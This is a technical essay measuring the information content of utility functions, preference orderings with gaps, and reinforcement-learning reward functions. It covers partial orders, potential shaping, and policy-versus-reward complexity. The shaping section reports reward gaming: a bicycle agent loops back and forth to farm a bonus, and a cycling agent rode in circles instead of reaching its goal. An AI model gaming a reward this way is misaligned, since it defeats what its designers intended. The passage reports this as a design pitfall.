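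An ordering of gambles contains the spacing between utilities, and we can extract it with yes-or-no questions. We first pair up the ten outcomes and ask which of each pair is better, which takes 5 questions. Finding the best of the five winners takes 4 more, and finding the worst of the five losers takes another 4. For each of the other eight outcomes, we then ask whether the person prefers it to an even chance of the best and the worst. If she does, we try a 75% chance of the best, and if not, 25%. Each answer halves the range, so eight answers locate the utility to within 1/256. The total is 13 + 64 = 77 questions. Since a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, no procedure could reliably do it in fewer than 71. The program that asks the questions is the same for everyone, so it adds only a constant to the length of the description.

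### Exact ties

The numbers so far have been short enough to write out. A program can also represent a number, such as pi, by computing it to any accuracy we ask for. Mathematicians call such numbers computable. A program can compare two computable numbers by calculating more digits until it finds a difference, but if the numbers are equal it will never stop, because the next digit might always differ.

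No cleverer method works in general. For any program, we can define a number whose nth decimal place is 1 if the program halts at step n and 0 otherwise. This number equals zero only if the program never halts. We could therefore use a general test for equality to find out which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, studied computability for consumers who choose between bundles of goods. They count a strict preference as computable if a program can confirm it whenever it holds, even if the program may run forever when it doesn't. They proved that every computable utility function represents a computable preference, and that every computable preference can be represented by a computable utility function. Indifference is generally not computable, so they replaced the standard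 construction, which relies on it, with one that uses only strict comparisons. Their method lists bundles with rational quantities, assigns them fractions between 0 and 1 in order of preference, and approximates the utility of any other bundle ever more closely from above and below.

Richter and Wong's bundles are certain, so the spacing between their utilities is arbitrary. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild proves a similar result for gambles, where the spacing is meaningful. The main assumption is that, for any simple gamble, a program can list everything the person strictly prefers to it and everything she likes strictly less. A program can then compute her utility function from her preferences.

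The classical proof shows that an indifference probability exists but not how to calculate it. Li describes the Lean version as yielding explicit procedures, but it assumes that we can always decide whether two real numbers are equal, and the code marks its definition of expected utility as noncomputable. In the other direction, from utilities to preferences over gambles, Lopez-Wild has a proof only for sets of outcomes that are computably compact, a technical condition that any finite set meets.

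Exact ties add little to an estimate in bits. Suppose a program has the utilities of the ten outcomes as computable numbers and must output their ranking, including ties. It can't work out in general which outcomes tie, but it can if we also give it the number of different utility levels. It calculates digits until the outcomes have separated into that many groups, and any outcomes still together are tied. The number of levels is between 1 and 10, so this hint takes at most 4 bits. For a million outcomes, it would take at most 20. But the program may have to run for a very long time, so the hint helps less if we use the resource-bounded version of K.

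### How precise human preferences are

The choice of 8 bits was arbitrary, and experiments suggest that many human preferences are less precise than that. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) asked people to compare lotteries with a list of guaranteed sums of money. For each sum, subjects could say that they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure.

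One lottery paid £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise, and the sums ran from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. To illustrate the method, Cubitt and colleagues describe an imaginary subject who is unsure about sums between £23.50 and £26.50, a range of £3. Eight-bit precision would divide the £18 scale into steps of about 7p, far finer than this subject could use.

Subjects' pay did not depend on these reports of doubt, so some may have said "not sure" only because the form offered it. But they also had to mark the exact point at which they would switch from the lottery to the money, and that answer could determine their pay. The unsure ranges were strongly associated with how much these paid answers varied. Repeating the task did not systematically change the ranges, so the doubt was not just due to unfamiliarity with it.

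It is less clear whether imprecision explains why people depart from expected utility theory. Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, used it to explain why people sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Cubitt and colleagues found little connection between imprecision and the violations they tested, which related to the independence axiom. The two experiments covered different violations, so both results could be right.

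If the imaginary subject's utility for money is close to a straight line over this range, £3 out of £18 is roughly a sixth of the scale. Suppose she can rank our ten outcomes strictly but can place each of the middle eight only in one of six equal bands between worst and best. The bands must follow the ranking, which leaves 1,287 possible assignments, or about 10.3 bits. Adding 21.8 bits for the ranking gives a rough total of 32 bits, less than half of the 70.5. Most of the 32 bits now describe the ranking rather than the spacing.

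This calculation treats her ranking of sure outcomes as more precise than her attitude to risk, which is often realistic. Nearly everyone is sure that £25 is better than £24, including people who can't say whether either is better than the lottery. The calculation also assumes that she has a definite utility for each outcome and that we know it only roughly. But she may have no preference within the range where she is unsure. In that case the completeness axiom fails, and a more precise number would not describe her any better.

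## Measuring a preference ordering with gaps

Someone who prefers neither £25 to a lottery nor the lottery to £25 may be indifferent between them, or her ordering may have a gap there. We can't tell which from a single choice, because she has to take one of them either way, but we can find out by raising the £25 slightly. If she is indifferent, she should prefer £25.50 to the lottery, because she prefers £25.50 to £25 and finds £25 exactly as good as the lottery. If she still has no preference at £25.50, her ordering has a gap.

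Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory for people with gaps in their preferences. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Some choices are too hypothetical or too complicated for a person to answer honestly, and he doubted that rationality requires an answer.

Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) applies the small-improvement test to careers. Suppose neither a career in corporate law nor one in philosophy is better than the other. An extra $1,000 in salary makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but it doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. So the two careers were not equally good to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version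 of the test, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Chang argues that we can fail to rank two options even when we aren't ignorant of which is better. Her example is a choice between a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea. A drinker who has tasted both is the authority on which tastes better to her, and she can judge that neither does and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't beat the coffee either. The example is less convincing for careers, because nobody can sample a career in full, and one may be better without our being able to tell. Other philosophers reply that "better" is vague, so one of the usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds but it is indeterminate which.

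Chang herself thinks some of these pairs are comparable, by a fourth relation she calls being *on a par*. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly less creative than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly comparable with the bad sculptor. A tiny step in one respect shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

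What we should measure depends on which of these views is right. If we are merely ignorant, the person has a complete ranking and only our record of it has gaps. If "better" is vague, we should measure the set of rankings that the word allows. If some options really are incomparable, we should measure an ordering with gaps. If some are on a par, we also need a mark on each open pair to show whether the two options are on a par or incomparable. The marks take at most one bit per open pair, and probably far less if comparability is as regular as Chang's series suggests.

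Economists face the same choice when they work from data. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) note that people may be intrinsically indecisive, or may have complete preferences that the data only partly identify. More data would fill the gaps only in the second case.

### Counting orderings with gaps

Mathematicians call an ordering with gaps but no ties a partial order. Like a complete ranking, it must be transitive. Three outcomes can be partially ordered in 19 ways. In one of these, no outcomes are compared. In six, only one pair is compared, and another six are complete rankings. In the remaining six, one outcome is ranked above or below both of the others, which are not compared with each other.

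For ten outcomes, OEIS's *A001035* gives 6,611,065,248,783 partial orders, or 42.6 bits. OEIS's *A000798* gives the count when we allow ties as well.

| Ordering of ten outcomes | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No ties, no gaps | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Ties, no gaps | 102,247,563 | 26.6 |
| Gaps, no ties | 6,611,065,248,783 | 42.6 |
| Ties and gaps | 8,977,053,873,043 | 43.0 |

We can check the last row against the one above it. We build an ordering with ties and gaps by sorting the ten outcomes into groups of equally good ones, then choosing a partial order of the groups. For two groups, for instance, there are 511 ways to sort the outcomes and three partial orders, which gives 511 × 3 = 1,533 orderings. Adding up these products for every number of groups from one to ten gives exactly 8,977,053,873,043.

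Gaps take so many bits to describe because one gap doesn't imply another. In a strict ranking, each comparison helps determine others, so the 45 pairs of outcomes take 21.8 bits rather than 45. But if there is a gap between A and B and another between B and C, we learn nothing about how A compares with C.

The effect is much larger with 100 outcomes. We can put 50 of them in an upper group and 50 in a lower group, and leave every pair within a group open. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs with one outcome from each group. For each of these pairs, we can either say that the upper outcome is better or leave the pair open. Every combination of answers satisfies transitivity, and so is a valid partial order, because no outcome is both above one outcome and below another. This gives 2^2,500 different partial orders, so the counting bound is at least 2,500 bits, compared with 525 bits for a strict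 ranking of 100 outcomes.

This construction gives about n²/4 bits for n outcomes, whereas a strict ranking takes roughly n log2 n. Kleitman and Rothschild proved in *The number of finite topologies* (1970) that n²/4 is the right growth rate. They counted topologies, which on a finite set correspond one to one with orderings that allow ties and gaps. A sharper formula for partial orders, from their *Asymptotic enumeration of partial orders on a finite set* (1975), gives about 2,650 bits for 100 outcomes. For a million outcomes, the n²/4 bound is about 250 billion bits, against 18.5 million for a strict ranking. The n²/4 formula is inaccurate for small sets, giving 25 bits at n = 10 when the true figure is 42.6.

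These bounds allow for any pattern of gaps, but a particular source of gaps may allow far fewer patterns. Suppose that each of the 100 outcomes has a range of values, like the range of sums about which Cubitt and colleagues' imaginary subject was unsure, and that one outcome is preferred to another only if its whole range lies higher. The order of the 200 endpoints then determines the preference ordering. Since the lower end of each range must come before its upper end, there are 200!/2^100 possible orders, so 1,145 bits are enough. That is about twice the figure for a strict ranking, but less than half of 2,650.

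The number of bits is also a poor guide to how many questions we would have to ask. If a person ranks no outcome against any other, her ordering has a very short description. But, as Faigle and Turan point out, an algorithm can establish that she ranks none of them only by asking about every pair, because any pair it skipped might be the exception. That takes 45 questions for ten outcomes and 4,950 for a hundred.

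### The cost of completing an ordering

So far, gaps have made orderings longer to describe, but they can also make them shorter. A simple rule may fully specify an ordering with gaps, and filling those gaps may take a lot of extra information.

Suppose our ten outcomes combine five levels of hunger with the presence or absence of a free press. The rule "better in at least one respect and worse in none" settles 35 of the 45 pairs. It leaves open the other ten, in which one outcome has less hunger and the other has a free press. 42 strict rankings agree with the rule, so we need up to log2 42, or about 5.4 bits, to specify one of them.

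The same reasoning works for any partial order P. If e(P) is the number of strict rankings consistent with P, and R is one of them, then:

K(R) ≤ K(P) + log2 e(P) + a small overhead

A program can generate P, list all its completions and pick the right one by its position in the list.

The difference can be large when there are more respects. Suppose we already have measurements of every outcome in 100 respects. The program for "better in every respect" is a short loop, and it is the same length for 100 respects as for two. A complete ordering by weighted sum also needs 99 relative weights, since only their ratios matter, and these take 792 bits at 8 bits each. Unless the weights follow some pattern, the complete ordering is much more complex, which is the opposite of what the counting bounds suggest.

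The short rule is short partly because it ranks so few pairs of outcomes. If outcomes score independently and at random in k respects, the chance that one of a given pair is better in all of them is 2/2^k. For ten respects, that is one pair in 512, so an AI with only this rule would lack guidance on almost every choice it faced. People can compare far more pairs. Most would accept a slightly duller job for twice the pay, even if they couldn't name an exact exchange rate between pay and how interesting the work is.

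A more realistic ordering might therefore use a range for each weight and rank two outcomes only if every permitted set of weights puts them in the same order. A range has two ends, so it takes about 15 bits at the same precision, and 99 ranges take nearly 1,500, which makes this ordering longer than one without gaps. Gaps therefore save bits when a person has no view about a trade-off, but add bits when the person has a vague view with definite limits.

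For very large sets of outcomes, filling the gaps in a preference ordering can take nearly as many bits as ranking everything from scratch, even when a person has already compared many of the pairs. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (McDiarmid, Penman and Iliopoulos, 2016) studies how many completions a partial order can have, given the share of pairs it compares. One case is a random version of the ranges above, in which each of n outcomes gets a random interval. Close to a third of the pairs are then comparable, but the number of completions is still n! divided by a factor whose logarithm is only proportional to n. Since log2 n! grows like n log n, the existing comparisons save a shrinking share of the bits as n increases.

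These bit counts apply only if one particular completion is the right one. If any completion will do, a few lines of code can produce one, for example by repeatedly picking, from the outcomes not yet ranked, the alphabetically first one to which no other is preferred. Similarly, even spacing gave *some* utility function with no extra bits. If the person really has no preference between two outcomes, there is no correct way to fill the gap, and the extra bits describe the programmer's decision rather than the person's values.

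### Unanimity among utility functions

With gambles, we can't list an ordering pair by pair, because there are infinitely many of them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, found what takes the place of the utility function. They kept the other standard axioms, with continuity in a slightly stronger form, and showed that there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any gambles p and q:

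p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for *every* u in U

An ordering of gambles with gaps ranks two gambles only when all the utility functions in the set U agree on their order. If U has one member, or several that are rescalings of one another, the ordering has no gaps, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

Aumann's paper gives an example of a gap between gambles. A person prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. With the chances reversed, she prefers the lottery, but she won't name a break-even point. Let tea be worth 1 and coffee 0, and let U contain two functions, one with cocoa at 0.4 and the other with cocoa at 0.6. Under both functions, cocoa ranks above the lottery with a 25% chance of tea and below the one with a 75% chance. At a 50% chance, the first function ranks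 the lottery higher and the second ranks cocoa higher, so that pair is open.

Aumann's theory used a single utility function u. If she prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility, but the converse can fail. For example, a function with cocoa at 0.5 agrees with all her preferences, but it also ranks cocoa above a 45% chance of tea, though she has no preference between them. A single function is therefore not enough to recover the gaps in her ordering. Aumann (1964) acknowledged that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering, as the two expected utilities do here.

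We need to encode the set U, but different sets can give the same ordering. We could add functions with cocoa anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 to the two above without changing any comparison, because whenever those two rank a pair of options the same way, so does every function between them. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets give the same ordering if and only if they become identical once we add to each all its positive multiples, sums and limits, and all constant shifts. As with the scale of a single utility function, we can handle this by taking the shortest program for any set that gives the right ordering.

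That program can be shorter than the total length of the functions in U, because they often share most of their content. In the ten-outcome world, a normalised utility function takes 70.5 bits at 8-bit precision. A second function that differs only in the value of one middle outcome adds 11 bits rather than another 70.5, with three bits to identify the outcome and eight to give its new value.

We can also give each of the eight middle outcomes a range of utilities and let U contain every function that stays within the ranges. Choosing the low or high end for each outcome gives 2^8 = 256 extreme functions, and leaving out any of them would change the ordering. Listing them all would take about 18,000 bits. Each range takes about 15 bits, so specifying U by the eight ranges and the names of the best and worst outcomes takes about 127 bits.

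A set can be simpler than most of its members. Suppose again that A to J differ only in how many people go hungry, from none to nine, and let U contain every utility function that never rises as hunger rises. U is infinite, but the previous sentence describes it fully. A program can check with nine comparisons whether every function in U rates one gamble at least as high as another. For each number n from zero to eight, the first gamble must give at least as high a chance as the second that n or fewer people go hungry. By contrast, a single member of U needs up to 48.5 bits for its spacing. The ranking of outcomes that are certain has no gaps, but members of U can disagree on whether B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C.

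Another way to encode gaps is to give every gamble a range of utilities and compare only gambles whose ranges don't overlap. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) gives axioms for representations with utility intervals. These intervals can look like the ranges in U, but they give different orderings. If the legal career has a wide range, an extra $1,000 moves the range only slightly, so the old and new ranges overlap and the career with the raise counts as no better than the same career without it. Under unanimity, every function in U can agree that the raise is an improvement, even if they disagree about how the legal career compares with philosophy. *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues, with a mathematical proof, that an interval representation of value is incompatible with parity.

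The unanimity theorem also has limits. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a natural form of continuity guarantees a representing set when the space of gambles has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many. This doesn't matter for our example, because ten outcomes give only nine dimensions. It could matter for someone who wants to rank every possible future of the world, because there may be no representing set to measure.

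Once we have U, completing the ordering can again add little complexity. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* describes a cautious completion that uses the same U. It values each gamble over money at the lowest certain sum that any function in U treats as equally good. This rule has a fixed length, but the resulting ordering generally violates independence, the axiom that Allais's subjects violated. For a finite list of functions, we could instead order gambles by the average of the functions, which satisfies all the axioms. But the average depends on how we scale the functions relative to one another, which her preferences don't determine.

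### Whether an AI can keep the gaps

An AI that acts for someone may need a complete ordering even if she doesn't have one. The main argument for this is the money pump. An agent with an offer of a legal career plus $1,000 could swap it for the philosophical career, since it has no preference between them. It could then swap the philosophical career for the legal career without the $1,000, since it has no preference there either. It would end up with something strictly worse than it started with, even though it knew which swaps were coming.

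The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. This policy rules out the second swap. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices, the policy never makes it act against a strict preference.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends the money-pump argument, objects that the policy makes no sense at the second choice. The legal career with the raise is no longer available by then, so the agent has no reason to refuse the one without it. He adds that an agent can also avoid the pump by having complete preferences, so wanting to avoid it can't by itself justify the policy.

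If Thornley is right, the programmer can encode the ordering with its gaps and add a few lines for the policy. The agent also has to remember what it has turned down, but it builds that record while it runs, so the record doesn't add to the length of the description. If Gustafsson is right, a rational agent needs a complete ordering, and the programmer must either supply the missing weights or accept an arbitrary completion.

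Neither answer describes a person's own values. When Thornley suggested that ordinary people have gaps in their preferences, Gustafsson replied that lots of people may be irrational. So rationality could require complete preferences even if an accurate description of a person's preferences has gaps. If a person has no settled trade-offs between 100 respects, the 792 bits of weights would belong in the goal of the AI that serves them but not in a description of their values.

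## Measuring a reward function

A reward function scores each step an agent takes, whereas utility functions and preference orderings compare outcomes, or gambles over outcomes. Goals usually take the form of reward functions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward.

The standard mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of where each action leads from each state, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. An agent that collects rewards r1, r2, r3 and so on gets a total of

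r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + …

The reward function alone doesn't determine which futures are better, because the ranking also depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 on the next step or a reward of 2 five steps after that. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth about 1.18 and the agent should wait. If γ is 0.8, it is worth about 0.66 and the agent should take the earlier reward.

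The agent also chooses actions rather than whole futures, so we need to know where its actions lead. Suppose there are ten states, A to J, with four actions available in each. If every action has a definite result, a map of this environment has 40 entries with ten possibilities each, which takes 133 bits. We have to count those bits, plus a few for the discount rate, if we want to turn a reward function into a ranking of plans, but not if we are training an agent in an environment that is already known.

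### Potential shaping

Doubling every reward doesn't affect what an agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger freedom. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add the following amount to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same, whatever potentials we choose. To see why, we can add up the extra rewards along a route that starts at s0 and goes through s1, s2 and so on:

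[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + … = −Φ(s0)

The γΦ(s1) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s1) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, the leftover term shrinks to zero. The return of every route from s0 therefore changes by the same amount, which the agent can't influence because it is already at s0. Policies that were nearly optimal stay nearly optimal too.

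Other bonuses can reward the wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. A designer who wants it to learn faster adds 3 for every move towards the goal. The bicycle now gains 2 when it moves forward and still loses 1 when it moves back, so it gains 1 each time it does both. Without discounting, it does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar result in 1998, when their cycling agent rode in circles around its starting point. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bicycle loses 4 when it moves back. Going forward and back then loses 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

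Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment. In a particular environment, other changes may preserve it too. For example, lowering the reward for an action that is already a mistake doesn't change the optimal policy, although it makes the mistake worse.

Shaping creates the same difficulty for K as the arbitrary scale of a utility function, since random potentials can make the reward function for a simple task very complex. Potentials can also contain useful information. Suppose Φ(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from state s. After shaping, the agent can find its best action just by comparing the expected rewards for the next step, because the planning is already in the reward function. The shaped reward function may be much longer than the original, but it expresses the same goal, so we should measure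 the shortest reward function in the equivalence class.

The equivalence class depends on the discount rate, since γ appears in the formula. If we shape a reward function for γ = 0.9 and then use it with γ = 0.99, each arrival in a state s′ adds an extra reward of −0.09Φ(s′). The potentials can be as large as we like, so this extra reward could outweigh the original rewards.

This problem affects people who infer rewards from behaviour, because behaviour doesn't reveal which potentials are present. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward function inferred with this ambiguity isn't guaranteed to work at a different discount rate, even a very similar one. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about small changes in the environment. We can therefore discard the potentials only if the discount rate and the environment will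 stay fixed.

### Counting bits for ten states

A full reward table for ten states and four actions has 40 numbers, or 320 bits at 8-bit precision. Shaping removes ten of them, one for each state. For instance, if each state's potential is the total reward the agent would get from there by always taking the first action, the first action's shaped reward is zero in every state. Dividing by the size of the remaining entry that is largest in absolute value removes one more number. That leaves 29 numbers, or 232 bits, plus about 6 bits to record which entry was the largest and whether it was positive. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't remove another number, because shaping can already add a constant by giving every state the same potential.

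If the reward depends only on the state, the reward function consists of ten numbers. We can set the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1, as with a utility function, and the count is again 70.5 bits.

A deterministic policy assigns one of four actions to each of ten states, which takes 20 bits to specify. The simplest useful reward function gives a reward of 1 in a goal state and 0 everywhere else. Specifying it only requires identifying the goal state, which takes 3.3 bits.

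| Description | What it specifies | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward table | 40 numbers | 320 |
| Full table without shaping and scale | 29 numbers | 232 |
| Reward that depends only on the state | Best, worst and 8 numbers | 70.5 |
| Deterministic policy | 10 choices from 4 actions | 20 |
| Reward for reaching one goal state | 1 choice from 10 states | 3.3 |

A reward function can be over eleven times as long as a policy, or a sixth as long. Which of the two is longer depends on how much structure the reward has.

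Most of the 232 bits make no difference to optimal behaviour. There are only 2^20 policies, so if we break ties by a fixed rule, about 2^212 reward tables lead to each policy on average. The extra bits describe how bad each mistake is and which action is best if the first choice becomes unavailable. Someone with detailed opinions about every dish on a menu may still order the same favourite every week, in which case her policy is much simpler than her reward function.

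The opposite can happen too. Goal-state rewards can produce at most ten of the 1,048,576 possible policies, again with a fixed rule for ties. A policy table that looks random probably has no short reward function behind it.

Eight bits per number may not be precise enough for a reward function. When we round a utility function, each outcome's error counts once, but an agent can meet the same error in a rounded reward function on every step, so the total can be wrong by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much. This factor grows as γ approaches 1, so an agent that looks further ahead needs a more precise reward function. For γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, and we would need about seven more bits per number to compensate, which takes the 29 numbers from 232 bits to 435.

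These counts also leave out goals that no reward on states and actions can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such goals exist, and gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given task and environment whenever there is one. For example, suppose an agent keeps passing through two junctions, and we want it to turn the same way at both but don't care which way. If a reward makes "left at both" and "right at both" optimal, then left and right must each be optimal at each junction, so "left at one and right at the other" is optimal too.

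We can often fix this by adding memory to the state. Klassen describes a grid in which an agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the state includes a record of the flags collected so far. If we want to reward an agent in the ten-state world for having visited both A and B, we have to add two bits of memory. This turns 10 states into 40, and the full reward table grows from 320 bits to 1,280. Representing human values this way seems to take a lot of memory, because whether someone ought to be somewhere can depend on a promise she made last year.

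### Reward as the shortest description of a task

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which covers how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) still gives succinctness and transferability as the main strength of learning rewards.

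Driving illustrates Ng and Russell's point that a reward function can be shorter than a policy. A policy has to cover every traffic situation, and there are far too many to list. A reward function might be a weighted sum of some features, such as speed, distance from pedestrians and whether the car runs a red light. Twenty weights at 8 bits each take 160 bits, assuming the car can already detect the features.

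Kolmogorov complexity gives a different picture. If a program receives a finite environment as input, including its discount rate, it can find an optimal policy as follows:

1. Generate the reward function from its shortest description.
2. Go through every possible policy and calculate the total it can expect from each state.
3. Print a policy that does at least as well as every other from every state, and use alphabetical order to break ties.

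There is always a policy that is best from every state at once, so step 3 succeeds. In the ten-state world, the program goes through all 1,048,576 policies and solves ten linear equations for each. The code for these steps has a fixed length c, so:

K(optimal policy given the environment) ≤ K(reward function) + c

Suppose a policy and a reward function can both be described using the environment, without counting the environment's own length, and computing time is unlimited. A policy is then at most a constant longer than the reward function it is derived from. This doesn't limit how long the reward function can be. But the shortest reward function that picks out a given policy is at most a constant longer than the policy, because we can write one that gives a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes. The policy and its shortest reward function are therefore equally long, up to a constant.

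A reward function can be consistent with an agent's behaviour without picking it out. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour and gives no information about what the agent wants. Ng and Russell regard the large number of reward functions that fit the same behaviour as a key problem. They prefer functions that clearly separate the observed policy from other policies and that are zero in most states.

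Ng and Russell's claim makes more sense if we drop one of the two assumptions. Suppose first that we don't take the environment as given when we measure complexity. A policy for reaching the exit of a maze then has to include much of the maze's layout, and a new maze needs a new policy, while the reward function is still just "reach the exit". This advantage applies more to a reward that someone writes down than to one inferred from behaviour, which may contain potentials that only work in the old maze.

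### Limits on running time

The other assumption is unlimited computing time. In chess, for example, given the rules and a reward of one point for a win, a program of a few pages could find a perfect policy by working backwards from every possible final position, so K(policy) is small. But chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them per second would need over 3 billion billion years to get through them all.

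The strongest chess engines therefore combine a limited search with a neural network, whose millions of learned numbers estimate how good a position is. Such an engine takes far longer to describe than the reward function, and it still doesn't play perfectly. A programmer who trains an agent has to write only the reward function, but the trained system has to store a way to choose actions in time.

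We should be careful about inferring that a fast policy for chess must be long, because nobody has ruled out a short, fast rule for perfect play. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, points out that a policy can be very hard to find and still be short. Similarly, whether a given program ever halts can be recorded in a single bit, though no general method can find that bit.

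To prove that some policies have no short description, Liberatore measures everything in circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size limits both the length of its description and the work needed to run it, so this is a resource-bounded measure. It also allows compact descriptions of environments. Liberatore's example is ten coins with ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. That sentence describes the environment completely, whereas a full table has 10,485,760 probabilities.

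He proves that some environments with short descriptions have no optimal policy of comparable size. The smallest optimal policy grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the description, which includes the reward function. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, doesn't collapse to one of its lower levels. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

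Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) had already found a similar gap for rewards that are just weighted sums. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, they built environments with such rewards in which neither the optimal policy nor the value function has a short form.

A value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally. The Q-function gives this total for each action in each state. With unlimited computing time, the Q-function is about as complex as the reward function, because each determines the other given the environment. Computing the reward from Q is much easier than the reverse, which requires planning over all future steps. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discount factor γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state.

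According to *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), even in trivial cases an environment made of simple, separate parts can have a value function that isn't made of simple parts, because the parts of the environment affect one another over time.

### Simple rewards with hard policies

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives especially clear examples of these gaps. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three statements holds, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition.

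In the environment, the state contains a formula, an assignment and a step counter. On the first step, the agent can give up and receive a reward of 0.5 at the end. If it goes on, it sets the variables one at a time, and receives 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.

The reward function is easy to compute, since it only has to check a finished assignment against each condition. A circuit can do this with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the size of the formula, which puts the reward function in the class AC0. The effects of the actions are also in AC0. But the optimal first move is to go on if the formula has a solution and to give up if it doesn't, so the optimal policy solves 3-SAT. Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, as is computing the value function. They extend the construction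 to every other NP-complete problem.

The policy still has low Kolmogorov complexity because a few lines of code can try every assignment, but with 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments to try. Only a resource-bounded measure shows the difference in complexity between this policy and its reward function.

In a second environment, the policy is easy to compute and the value function is hard. The state contains a circuit of n gates whose outputs are unknown at first. On each step the agent picks a gate, and the environment works out its output if the gate's inputs are known. The reward is 1 if the circuit's final output is 1. The agent can work through the gates in order, and Feng and Zhong prove that an optimal policy is in AC0. But computing the value of the starting state requires knowing what the circuit will output. This problem is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem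 a computer can solve in polynomial time. P-complete problems probably can't be sped up much by parallel computation.

In these examples the reward function and the environment are the easiest to compute, followed by the policy and then the value function. Part of this order holds quite generally. If there aren't too many actions, an optimal policy is never much harder to compute than the Q-function, because we can get the policy by picking the action with the highest Q-value, which takes little extra circuitry.

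Feng and Zhong acknowledge that the rest of the order can fail. If an environment has very complicated dynamics and a reward of zero everywhere, "always take the first action" is an optimal policy and the value of every state is zero, so the environment is the most complex object. They consider such cases pathological.

This counterexample matters less for measuring values than it seems to, because all the complexity is in the environment and the reward function is as simple as it could be. The person with opinions about every dish is a better counterexample, and she isn't a pathological case. If her orders don't affect her later options, shaping can't shorten her reward function by more than ten numbers in the ten-state world, yet her policy is just "order the favourite".

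### What the proofs assume

Feng and Zhong proved that the reward functions are in AC0 and that the policy for the 3-SAT environment is NP-complete. We can conclude that no program runs this policy in polynomial time only if we also assume that P differs from NP, which is unproven. Showing that every circuit for the policy must be large requires the stronger assumption that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

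Feng and Zhong also argue that a neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't represent these policies. This argument needs a weaker assumption, that NP contains problems outside TC0, a class slightly larger than AC0 that includes everything such networks can compute. Their result about value functions assumes that P also contains problems outside TC0. Both results extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The results apply to a single pass through the network, so they don't limit an agent that can reason for many steps before it acts.

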